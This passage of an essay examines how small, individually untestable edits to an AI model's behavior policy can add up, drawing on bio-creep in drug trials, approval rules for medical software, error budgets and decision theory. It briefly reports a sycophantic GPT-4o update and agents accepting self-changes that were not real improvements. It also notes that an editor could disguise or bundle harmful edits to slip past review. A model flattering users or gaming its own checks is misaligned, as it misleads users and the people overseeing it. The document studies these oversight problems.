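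A developer could base the prior on its own records. Suppose the measured effects of many past edits have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each measurement had a standard error of 1.4. Most of that spread is due to chance, and removing it leaves a true spread of √(1.5² − 1.4²), or about 0.54 points, which supports the confident reviewer. However, a normal distribution with that spread puts the probability of a 3-point drop below one in ten million. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code was also a short instruction, and it lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent. A realistic prior therefore has to assign more probability to rare edits that do far more damage than usual.

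## How undetected changes add up over many approvals

Suppose a developer makes 20 small edits in a year, and each lowers compliance by 0.3 points on the broad test of 596 prompts, for a total of 6 points. With one answer per prompt, the test can reliably detect only drops of 3.9 points or more. For each edit, it has about a 4 percent chance of showing a significant decline, compared with 2.5 percent for an edit that changes nothing. About one of the 20 tests will probably show a significant decline, and the reviewers will have no way to tell that edit from the others.

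The reviewers could detect the total loss if they compared each new version with an anchor, a fixed earlier version. After 13 edits, the loss is 3.9 points, and a test on the same 596 prompts has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. After 20 edits, the chance is above 95 percent. To detect a single 0.3-point step, the reviewers would need about 98,600 prompts. The anchor comparison needs far fewer because the loss grows with every edit while the chance error stays about the same. With 20 answers per prompt, which is OpenAI's practice, the reviewers could detect the decline after four to seven edits.

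Adding up the 20 measured differences is a poor substitute for the anchor comparison if each test uses new prompts, because the errors add up too and give the total a standard error of about 6.3 points. But if every test uses the same prompts and the same saved answers, the intermediate scores cancel, and the sum is the last version's score minus the first's. A developer who saves every version's answers can therefore make the anchor comparison with almost no extra work. The reviewers must score all the answers with the same judge and the same policy text, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the model.

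The choice of test matters as much as the anchor. Suppose the editor of the warning clause makes a series of edits like "seems unaware of", each lowering the warning rate by 2 points. A test with 100 warning scenarios can detect a drop of about 11 points, so it would probably reveal the decline after six edits. By then the warning rate would have fallen from 80 percent to 68 percent, and 120,000 more conversations a week would go without a warning. On the broad test, each edit lowers the score by only 0.1 points. The total drop would not reach 3.9 points until the 39th edit, when the warning rate would be 2 percent.

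An anchor comparison also doesn't identify which edit caused the loss. If one edit caused most of it, reviewers can find that edit by testing a version from the middle of the series, then one from the middle of whichever half had the larger drop, and so on. This search doesn't work when every edit contributed a little. Reviewers who repeat the comparison after every edit need a stricter threshold for significance, as they would if they checked a live test every day.

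### Steady and random drift

The 6-point loss assumes that every edit does harm. If some edits help and others hurt, much of the damage cancels. Suppose each edit's true effect is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The variances of independent effects add, so after k edits the total has a variance of kτ² and a standard deviation of τ√k. The table compares the two kinds of drift:

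| Edits | Steady drift, 0.3 points lost per edit | Random drift, typical total when τ is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 6 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 30 points | 3 points |

Real drift probably has both a steady part and a random part. If the average edit loses μ points and the effects of individual edits have a standard deviation of τ, the steady part becomes larger than the random part after (τ/μ)² edits. If τ is 0.54 points, as the developer estimated from its own records, and the average loss is 0.1 points, that takes about 29 edits.

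Drift is likely to be steady when the same pressure acts on every edit. Users complain about lectures but rarely about missing warnings, so an editor who responds to complaints will keep lowering the warning rate. Selecting versions by users' approval can have the same effect. Copy edits and the random choices in retraining have no obvious direction and should mostly cause random drift.

Random drift can still do damage to individual clauses. If compliance on each of 225 clauses drifted independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the average would hardly change, but about five clauses would lose more than 2.7 points.

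### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians have long studied steady drift in drug trials. A new drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the comparison in the next trial. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* describes the resulting problem, called bio-creep, in which trials may find B non-inferior to A, C to B and D to C, although D is clearly worse than A.

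Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, shows how a lenient margin can let losses add up over successive approvals. In his example, a trial of 300 patients compares a new drug with an antibiotic that cures 80 percent of patients, using a margin of 15 points. The new drug can pass even if its measured cure rate is 5.9 points lower. If its true cure rate is 10 points lower, so that 30 percent of patients stay ill instead of 20 percent, it still has an 18 percent chance of passing. Fleming warns that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

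He illustrates the risk with drugs for patients who have a fever and too few white blood cells to fight a fungal infection. Doctors began using the first drug in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients. A second drug matched its success rate of 49 percent. A third, voriconazole, then had a success rate of 23.7 percent, compared with 30.1 percent for the second drug, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 points. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee found the evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 or 20 points, voriconazole would have passed and could have become the standard for a fourth drug. The trials defined a persistent fever differently, which partly explains why the second drug's success rate was 49 percent in one trial and 30 percent in the next. Because of this, nobody could measure the creep by comparing success rates across trials.

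Compliance with a behavior policy can creep downward in the same way, even when reviewers use a strict margin. With 2,200 prompts and a 2-point margin, an edit that lowers compliance by 0.6 points passes about half the time. If 20 such edits pass, compliance falls by 12 points, although each edit's effect was well within the margin.

It is less clear how often bio-creep occurs in medicine. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that margins don't prevent treatments from getting worse on average. But Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, found that bio-creep was rare under good conditions. They simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the next ten compared a new drug with the current standard.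 When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6 percent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in many settings none did.

These chains had two protections that a simple series of comparisons lacks. The simulated researchers estimated each new drug's benefit over a placebo by adding up the effects along the chain, and they allowed for the uncertainty in every link. They also made a new drug the standard only if its estimated effect was larger than the old standard's. Both protections depend on drugs working equally well in every trial. When the share of patients who could respond fell from one trial to the next, up to 16 percent of chains approved an ineffective drug. When the simulated researchers also ignored the uncertainty in their estimate of the standard drug's effect, up to 48 percent did.

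Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that chains ending in an ineffective drug tended to start with a trial that had overestimated the first drug. That error carried over into every later comparison. Reviewers of a behavior policy can reduce this risk by sampling many answers from the anchor version, which they need to do only once.

Two proposed remedies for bio-creep in medicine resemble the use of an anchor version. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing every new drug with the same high-quality standard.

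### Approval policies for medical software

Software makers can release an update far more easily than a drug company can develop a new drug, so bio-creep could happen much faster. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in programs that diagnose disease. They measured accuracy by sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

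Feng and colleagues call a new version acceptable relative to an older one if neither measure is more than 5 points lower and at least one is higher. The test therefore combines non-inferiority on both measures with superiority on at least one. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version. They compared six policies. One approves every update, and one approves none. Two apply the acceptability test at the 5 percent level, one against the last approved version and the other against the first. The last two compare each new version with every version approved so far and limit errors over time, one by limiting the number of bad approvals and the other by limiting the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements.

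In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal met the definition of acceptable, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between declining and improving every ten periods. The table shows the sensitivity of the final version and the largest average number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods. Specificity was nearly the same as sensitivity.

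| Policy | Gradual decline, final sensitivity | Gradual decline, bad approvals | Alternating, final sensitivity | Alternating, bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 percent | 0 | 69.7 percent | 0 |
| Approve everything | Not reported | Not reported | 71.1 percent | 15 |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5 percent | 1.18 | 80.1 percent | 0.02 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 percent | 0.06 | 74.9 percent | 6.3 |
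| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8 percent | 0 | 79.9 percent | 0 |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7 percent | 0 | 79.9 percent | 0 |

Under gradual decline, comparing only with the last version let both measures fall from about 79 to about 72 percent. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss. In the second simulation, however, the first version had a sensitivity of only 70 percent, so once the proposals had climbed to about 80, a declining version could still easily outperform it. Comparing with the first version therefore protects the original level of performance but not later gains. The two policies that limit errors did well in both simulations because they compare each candidate with both the first version and the best earlier one.

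China's device regulator, the NMPA, has a rule that partly guards against small losses adding up. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a manufacturer that retrains its software on new data must submit the change for review if performance differs significantly from the last registration, and can handle smaller changes itself. Because the comparison is with the last registration, small losses since then count together. But the rule depends on statistical significance, so software tested on a small sample could lose a good deal of accuracy before the manufacturer had to submit a change.

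### How an error budget works

Even a good test makes mistakes if reviewers use it often enough. A version that is worse by exactly the margin passes a non-inferiority test 2.5 percent of the time. If a developer proposes 20 such versions and tests each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. With 100 versions, the chance is about 92 percent.

The policy that limits the number of bad approvals treats these chances as a budget. In the simulations, the budget was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 periods. It works as follows:

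1. The developer proposes a version, and the procedure gives it a share of the budget. If all proposals get equal shares, each share is about 0.013. An unacceptable version then has at most a 1.3 percent chance of approval.
2. The procedure compares the new version with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also includes candidates that might win approval in the meantime.
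3. If the evidence is too weak, the candidate can wait while more data arrive, usually for up to five periods. The thresholds are strict enough to allow for the repeated checks.
4. If the candidate passes every comparison, it replaces the current version.
5. When the candidate's test is old enough to fall outside the window, its share returns to the budget.

The procedure can use the full share for each comparison, because an unacceptable version can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the share.

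The second policy lets developers earn extra budget by producing new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that a separate test has shown to be better than the previous benchmark. The total spending in a window, divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks, must stay at or below 0.2. A developer can therefore spend up to 0.2 with no new benchmarks and up to 0.6 with two. Feng and colleagues give no extra budget for ordinary approvals, because a developer could inflate their number by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other.

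Stricter tests delay good updates. To measure the effect of these delays, Feng and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the version in use over each simulation. In one simulation, the developer retrained the program on a growing set of data. In another, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures.

| Policy | Average sensitivity, growing data | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
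|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 92.2 percent | 79.0 percent |
| Compare with the first version | 84.5 percent | 77.9 percent |
| Compare with the last version | 84.0 percent | 77.1 percent |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 82.5 percent | 75.7 percent |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 82.5 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Never update | 57.4 percent | 68.2 percent |

All the policies that allowed updates ended with almost the same accuracy, about 95 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. The error limits therefore delayed improvement, lowering average sensitivity by 1.4 to 1.8 points compared with testing against only the last version. Approving everything looks best here because the developer mostly proposed improvements.

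The length of the window is a compromise. A very short window permits bad long-run behavior. If the window is infinite, the developer never gets any budget back, and approvals eventually become almost impossible. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without large losses in performance. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

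### When conditions change

All of this assumes that a version's past performance predicts its future performance. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by making accuracy rise and fall over time. When the accuracy of all versions rose and fell together, the policy still made almost no bad approvals, because the ranking of the versions stayed the same. When the versions peaked at different times, the policy approved updates just as they were about to become worse. The policy ended with a sensitivity of 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for a policy of never updating.

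Changes in ChatGPT's traffic are therefore dangerous only if they affect which version is better. If more users start asking about medical problems, the warning rate could fall for both the old and new wordings, and a comparison on the same conversations would still be fair. But if an edit makes the model better at long conversations and worse at short ones, whether it is an improvement depends on the mix of conversations. A new feature that changes the mix could then change which version is better.

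*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposed a method for approving updates when conditions change. It uses many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that would have done well on recent data. The program can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change gradually enough, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin. In simulations, the method learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

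A diagnostic program can abstain and leave the case to a doctor, but a chatbot has no equally safe alternative. Refusing to answer is itself a behavior that the policy governs, and a person on insulin who is refused advice about fasting may fast anyway. A developer could return to an older version instead, but nobody knows in advance how well that version will suit the new conditions.

### Reusing the same test

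The 2019 simulations used new patient data in every period, whereas developers of language models often test successive edits on the same prompts. Reusing prompts makes comparisons easy but creates another way for losses to accumulate. Suppose an editor writes 20 versions of the warning clause that all work equally well, runs each on the 596 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, chance alone will put that score about 1.8 points above the true rate. When the reviewers test that version again, the advantage will disappear.

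If the editor starts each round from the previous winner, the policy gradually adapts to the quirks of the test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who does this on purpose. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer made 50 small changes and tested each on the same 100 patients, learning only whether it had passed. Whenever a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction.

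With an ordinary test at the 10 percent level, the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75 percent of runs. The model's true AUC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, fell by 0.025 on average, although the test indicated a rise of at least 0.02.

Feng and colleagues first limit what the developer learns from each test to whether the edit passed. A developer who tests 20 edits could then encounter at most 2²⁰ − 1 (about a million) different tests, depending on which edits pass. A Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 5.5 standard errors, which requires about five times as many prompts. That is still fewer than the reviewers would need if they wrote a new set of the original size for every edit.

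The correction can be made less severe by transferring a passing version's share of the allowed error to later tests, and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions, which makes their errors overlap. In a second simulation, with 15 tests on 800 patients and a developer who mostly proposed improvements, the Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, and the best of the new methods approved 5.5.

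Reuse may do less harm in practice than these simulations suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory predicts. The simulated developer is much more like software that tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the best than like a person who changes three words for a stated reason. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a prompt both scored 66.7 percent on the 24 examples used to develop them, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 new examples.

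Recent work applies error budgets to AI agents that revise themselves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that up to 20.7 percent of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. The paper's method reduced that share to zero with almost no loss in final performance. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, also checks each change against a fixed error budget. The system solved four more of 52 programming tasks with one strong model and five more with another. By the rule of thumb for paired tests, 52 tasks are enough to reliably detect only a difference of at least about ten tasks, so these gains are weak evidence that the system works better.

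In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) offer a guarantee with no time limit for AI agents that analyze data and make a decision, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. They aim to keep the false-alarm rate of every version below 5 percent. The first update gets about 61 percent of the error budget for updates, the second 15 percent and the twentieth 0.15 percent, and the shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many updates follow. They test each new version on newly simulated data and compare it with one fixed reference version.

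In the drug example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the updates. When nobody checked them, the false-alarm rate reached 9.8 percent. A fixed benchmark let through versions above the 5 percent limit in a fifth of the runs. With the error budget, no version had a false-alarm rate above 4.5 percent, and the agent still achieved 82 percent of the power it would have had with the best choice of valid updates.

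Sun and colleagues can use a budget that never refills because they can simulate as many datasets as they need and know the right decision for each. Developers can also generate unlimited conversations, but they need someone to decide which answers comply. Sun and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the kinds of data in their simulation.

### Changes that interact

Adding up the effects of separate edits also assumes that each edit has the same effect regardless of the other changes. Suppose the reviewers separately test the warning edit and a system prompt instruction to give shorter answers against the same old version, and each lowers the warning rate from 80 to 78 percent. If the effects add up, the rate with both changes will be 76 percent. But a model that treats users as already aware of the dangers and also keeps its answers short might omit many more warnings. The rate might then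 fall to 70 percent, with the extra 6 points due to the interaction between the two changes.

To measure it, the reviewers need four versions: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both. They subtract the effect of the warning edit without the brevity line from its effect with it:

interaction = (70 − 78) − (78 − 80) = −6 points

This calculation uses four scores instead of two, which makes its variance about twice as large. So the reviewers need twice as many scenarios to detect an interaction as to detect an ordinary effect of the same size, and twice as many versions have to answer each scenario.

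Small interactions can add up, because 20 edits form 190 pairs. If the average interaction were only −0.05 points, the interactions would subtract 9.5 points in total, more than the 6 points lost to the edits individually. Most pairs probably don't interact, because they concern different subjects, and some interactions are favorable. For example, two edits that remove the same warnings do less damage together than their separate results suggest.

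Interactions can also break a statistical guarantee. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two tests each have a false-alarm rate near 5 percent, but an agent that runs the second whenever the first finds nothing has a false-alarm rate of 5.9 percent.

The order of testing determines which interactions reviewers can miss. If they test each edit on top of all the earlier ones, each result includes that edit's interactions with them. If they test several edits separately against the same old version and then combine them, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update, no result includes any interactions until they test the combination. An anchor comparison measures the total difference between two complete versions, so it includes every interaction.

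### From two measures to a whole policy

The medical software simulations used two fixed measures, and the right answer for every patient was known. The arithmetic of drift applies equally to language models, and so does the weakness of comparing each new version only with the previous one, but the approval policies are harder to transfer.

A behavior policy has hundreds of clauses, so testing whether a new version is acceptable on every clause relative to every earlier version would take far more prompts than testing it on two measures. Many harmless edits, such as copy edits, would also fail the half of the acceptability test that requires an improvement somewhere.

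When only a few measures are tracked, losses can build up in whatever they don't cover. In the first simulation, each proposal gave up some of one measure to gain on the other, and the policies detected the decline because they tracked both. If they had tracked sensitivity alone, a developer could have kept approving updates that raised it, with no limit on how far specificity fell. Similarly, an editor who tracks only the number of unwanted lectures could keep approving changes that reduce them but also remove needed warnings.

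The hardest problem is that developers sometimes change what they want. A diagnostic program should always find more sick patients, but a company may decide that its model should give fewer warnings. The drop in warnings will look like a decline when compared with the old anchor. Reviewers can choose a new anchor for the warning clause and keep the old one for all the others. They should also record how much of the drop they intended, because comparisons with the new anchor won't show the rest. If they choose a new anchor after every edit, they will again be comparing each version only with the one before it.

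## Rules for approving changes whose effect is unknown

A comparison with an anchor version may come months after an edit, but reviewers have to decide on release day whether the edit goes out. They usually have only a test too small to settle the question, so the decision depends on their default. They can approve an edit unless someone shows that it does harm, or reject it unless someone shows that it is safe. They can also choose the version with the lower expected loss, which is the severity of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, summed over all the mistakes.

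### Who should carry the burden of proof

People who favor approving by default point out that the old wording isn't right just because it is already in place. An editor usually proposes a change because the model is already doing something wrong, such as lecturing people about dangers they understand, and the problem continues while the change is delayed. Most small edits probably do little harm, and a company that required proof for every one would spend much of its testing budget on minor wording changes.

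People who favor rejecting by default point out that the developer runs the tests and gains from the release, while users bear the harm. Feng and colleagues recount that makers of medical products have modified them to make comparison harder for competitors, to extend patents and to sell a supposedly improved product. The FDA responded by requiring further studies when a company modifies a drug.

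Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, accept that a new treatment might reasonably carry the burden of proof when the existing one is known to work well. They reject this when doctors improvised the existing treatment in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a clause that has worked well for years deserves more protection from change than one the company rewrote last month.

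### What weak tests do to each rule

Suppose the company has released the "seems unaware of" wording, and an editor proposes restoring "has not mentioned". This repair would raise the warning rate from 78 back to 80 percent. Each cell of the table shows the chance that the rule approves the original harmful edit, followed by the chance that it approves the repair.

| Rule | 596 broad prompts | 100 warning scenarios | 3,100 warning scenarios |
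|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless significantly worse | 97 and 98 percent | 93 and 99 percent | 20 and 100 percent |
| Approve only if shown to be less than 2 points worse | 28 and 33 percent | 2.5 and 17 percent | 2.5 and 100 percent |
| Approve whichever version scores higher | 47 and 53 percent | 31 and 69 percent | 0.3 and 99.7 percent |

On the broad test, every rule is almost equally likely to approve the harmful edit and its repair, so the outcome depends on the default and on chance. Approving by default lets nearly everything through, while rejecting by default blocks two out of three repairs on the broad test and five out of six with 100 warning scenarios. A company that releases a harmful edit by mistake and then adopts a strict rule may be unable to undo the mistake. It could avoid this by letting reviewers restore a recently approved clause without a new test.

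### The case for smaller tests

The third rule in the table comes from decision theory. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, argue that researchers should make a trial large enough to keep the expected loss from a wrong choice below a limit, ε, set in advance. If one treatment is d points better than another, the expected loss is d times the chance of choosing the worse one. The limit has to hold for every possible pair of success rates, so researchers don't need a prior.

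For outcomes that are either success or failure, Manski and Tetenov calculated how many patients each treatment needs:

| Aim | Patients per treatment |
|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most 1 point, choosing the treatment that scored higher | 145 |
| Expected loss of at most 1 point, adopting the new treatment only if a 5 percent test favors it | 3,488 |
| 80 percent power to detect a 1-point difference | 30,912 |

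The first number is so small because larger mistakes are less likely. When two treatments are nearly equal, the worse one will score higher almost half the time, but choosing it loses little. As the difference grows, choosing the worse treatment would lose more but happens less often. The expected loss is greatest when the treatments differ by about 0.75 standard errors. The worse treatment then scores higher 23 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.17 standard errors.

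With 100 warning scenarios, the standard error is 4 points. Choosing the wording that scores higher therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.7 points. If the reviewers instead approve every edit that isn't significantly worse, the expected loss can reach 4.1 points.

The 2020 paper applies this reasoning to a trial of two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir, for severe COVID-19. Of 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit.

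Manski and Tetenov calculated that if such drugs cut the death rate from 25 to 20 percent, doctors who waited for a significant result would adopt them after 13 percent of trials of this size, and doctors who followed the better score would adopt them after 79 percent. If the drugs instead raised the death rate to 30 percent, doctors who waited would adopt them after 0.3 percent of trials, and doctors who followed the score after about 21 percent. Much larger trials later found that these drugs did not reduce deaths from COVID-19, so following the score in this case would have given patients a useless treatment and its side effects.

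In the case study *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, reducing the sample size of a completed trial made the result less likely to reach significance, but an economic analysis of the same data still usually favored adopting the treatment.

### Is an undetectable effect too small to matter?

An effect too small for a test to detect can still matter. Detection depends on the size of the test, while the harm depends on how many people the effect reaches and what happens to them. A test with 100 scenarios would probably miss the drop from 80 to 78 percent, and one with 3,100 would usually detect it, but either way the drop leaves 20,000 more conversations a week without a warning.

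Manski and Tetenov's argument supports tolerating uncertainty about an effect only when the expected loss is below a limit that reviewers have chosen for good reasons. One percentage point may be a sensible limit for a trial that guides treatment at a few hospitals, but across a million conversations a week, it would allow up to 10,000 missing warnings a week on average.

If the reviewers lower the limit to 1,000 missing warnings a week, or 0.1 points, they need about 4,600 scenarios to choose by score. That is far more than 100, but far fewer than the 1.26 million they would need to detect a 0.1-point effect with 80 percent power. A large number of users is therefore a good reason to run larger tests, but not to use the conventional power calculation. It also means that more people miss out when reviewers reject a good edit.

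A more serious objection is that a small average loss can consist of a large loss for a few people. Manski and Tetenov show that to minimize the average loss across a population, researchers should sample each group in proportion to its population share raised to the power of two thirds. A group one thousandth as common as another then gets one hundredth as many subjects, and the limit on its members' expected loss is ten times as high. To get the same limit for every group, researchers have to sample the same number of people from each.

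Some people may not be represented in the test. If 1 percent of the population is unlike anyone the researchers sampled, even a very large trial can't guarantee an expected loss below 1 point, because the chosen treatment could fail everyone in that 1 percent. A chatbot's developer has the same problem with conversations unlike any in its tests.

Losses can also add up when reviewers apply the rule many times. Suppose an editor proposes 20 edits that each lower compliance by 0.3 points, and the reviewers test each on 596 new prompts. If they choose by score, they will approve about eight and lose 2.5 points on average. They would lose 5.8 points if they approved by default and 1.4 if they used a 2-point non-inferiority margin. The margin does best here because every proposal is harmful, and it would do worst if every proposal were an improvement. Manski and Tetenov's calculations cover a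 single choice, and they acknowledge that no method yet exists for a series of choices in which the standard treatment changes.

They also set conditions for treating both options alike: the treatments should be carefully chosen, nobody running the trial should have a financial conflict of interest, and the trial should report every outcome that matters to patients. A developer testing its own product seldom meets the second condition, and a test that reports only one overall score doesn't meet the third. The sycophantic GPT-4o update appeared to do well with users, so a rule of choosing the higher score would have approved it too.

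### Judging an edit by its text

A broad test of 596 prompts contains about three conversations that the warning edit affects. A careful reader can find the kinds of situation it affects just by comparing the two wordings. Only the old wording calls for a warning when the user hasn't mentioned a danger but seems to know about it, and only the new wording calls for one when the user mentions a danger but badly misunderstands it. Someone who knows about diabetes would quickly think of a person who takes insulin and plans to fast.

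In text review, reviewers predict a change's effect from its wording instead of measuring it. This works best when the consequences follow directly from the meaning of the words, as they do here. Reviewers can't tell from the text how often the situation occurs or whether training will make the model follow the new wording.

Reviewers also miss problems, and what they catch depends on what they know. Human and automated reviewers both missed the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. When Anthropic later had two models review the same code with the surrounding files they needed, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

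An editor who wants to avoid scrutiny can call a substantive change a copy edit, or explain its benefits persuasively and leave out its risks. To make this harder, the company can require editors to list the situations where they expect the model to behave differently, and have someone else look for omissions. If the company later compares these predictions with test results, it will also learn how far it can trust its reviewers.

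### Bundles, audits and rollbacks

Reviewers can also combine edits until their total effect is large enough to measure. Detecting the 6-point loss from 20 equally harmful edits takes about 250 prompts, while detecting the 0.3-point loss from one of them takes roughly 400 times as many. If the edits have random effects that partly cancel, combining them reduces the number of prompts needed by a factor of only about 20.

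The result applies to the bundle as a whole, so a good edit can hide a bad one. If the company releases the warning edit together with a change that raises compliance by 2 points, the total still rises by 1.9. An editor could arrange this on purpose. Reviewers can limit the problem by requiring separate results for the behaviors each edit might damage, and by making sure they can remove any edit from the bundle. OpenAI included "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons from the GPT-4o update.

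A scheduled audit against an anchor version lets the company release edits immediately and measure their combined effect later. If the company releases the warning edit the day after a quarterly audit, about 260,000 conversations will go without a warning before the next audit. That audit might still miss the loss if it uses only the broad test. A team that wants a good result could also choose a favorable test or adopt a new anchor just beforehand. The company should set the date, the test and the anchor in advance, and have people who didn't write the edits run the audit.

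A company can also act before it has enough evidence by making an edit easy to reverse. A gradual release replaces some of the evidence from before launch with evidence from real use, and a rollback limits how long a mistake lasts. However, the company has to notice the mistake first. Anthropic's three faulty changes to Claude Code lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, although users were complaining for much of that time. Users would complain less about warnings the model left out. Restoring the old clause also doesn't help anyone the model has already failed to warn.

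People can use the ease of rolling back a change as an excuse to skip tests, especially if nobody has decided what result would trigger a rollback. One safeguard is to approve the edit with an expiry date. The company would restore the old wording after, say, eight weeks unless reviewers had tested the new wording on the behavior most at risk.

### Severe harms and testers' warnings

An approval rule can be lenient about bullet points and strict about suicide or medical emergencies. If severe harms have a tighter margin, good results elsewhere can no longer make up for them.

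The weak point is deciding which edits fall under the strict margin. An editor could describe the warning edit as a change of tone, even though it would leave some people unaware of a medical danger. If the company applies the strict margin to every edit, almost none will pass, and managers will get used to granting exceptions. Reviewers should classify an edit by the worst plausible result of following its wording, whatever the editor intended.

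OpenAI has promised to let testers' concerns block a launch, which gives weight to judgments it might otherwise dismiss because of its numerical results. But a tester could use a vague objection to stop a change they dislike, and managers who want a release could choose testers who seldom object.

A sensible compromise is to let a tester's concern delay a release long enough for someone to investigate it. If the tester thinks the model has stopped warning people who mention a risk in passing, the reviewers can check with about 60 targeted scenarios. If the tester can say only that the model feels wrong, the reviewers may need more conversations and a second tester before they know what to measure. If the possible harm is severe, the old version should stay in place until they finish.

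### Arguments from past performance

A record of hundreds of similar edits without trouble shows that such edits are rarely harmful only if the developer would have noticed the harmful ones. By the rule of three, if none of 200 edits was harmful, at most about 1.5 percent of such edits would be harmful. But if the developer tested them all on a few hundred broad prompts, its record would look much the same whether or not some of them did small amounts of harm.

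Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an old system's record can show about a replacement that people believe is better. One of their examples is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They make these assumptions:

- The new system does the same job as the old one in the same environment.
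- Each test is independent and representative of real use.
- The assessors can state their confidence, c, that the new system is at least as reliable as the old.

If the old system is known to fail with probability p each time it is needed, and nobody has tested the new one, the new system's expected failure probability is at most:

1 − c(1 − p)

With p at one in 1,000 and c at 90 percent, this limit is about 10 percent. It is that high because, in the remaining 10 percent of cases, the assessors haven't ruled out that the new system fails every time. Testing lowers the limit quickly. If the assessors are 99 percent sure that the old system's failure probability is no higher than one in 1,000, the limit falls to about 1.04 in 1,000 after 1,000 tests of the new system without a failure. Further successful tests can't lower it below one in 1,000 unless the assessors have reason to think that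 the old system was better than that.

A common shortcut is to use assessors' beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic even when everyone is certain the new system is no worse. The new system might have corrected only the old one's worst faults. It would then pass tests more easily, so passing would be weaker evidence that its remaining faults are rare. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 successful tests of the new system, the shortcut gives about 0.9 failures in 100,000, while the cautious limit is 2.6 in 100,000.

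The same method gives a misleading answer for the warning edit. Suppose the reviewers know that one in 10,000 of the old version's responses is harmful, and are 95 percent confident that the new wording is no worse. If they then find no harm in 3,100 ordinary conversations, the method gives an expected rate of at most about 1.06 in 10,000 for the new wording, but the true rate is two in 10,000. The method relied on the reviewers' misplaced confidence, and the test was so small that the new wording had a 54 percent chance of passing it.

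The argument therefore depends on where the confidence comes from. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of engineers adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. Confidence has a strong basis in this case because the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Confidence in a bug fix is weaker because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, and assessors should consider how often that has happened in similar projects.

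A policy edit that only added situations in which the model should warn would resemble the safety monitor, although retraining could still change other behavior. The change to "seems unaware of" adds some of these situations and removes others, so the old version's record doesn't provide the same assurance.

A good record can also mislead when the environment changes. Littlewood and colleagues mention the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused an inertial platform, part of the guidance equipment, from Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the platform. Similarly, a wording that worked well when people mostly asked for help with essays may work less well once many ask about their medication.

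### When the law requires a new review

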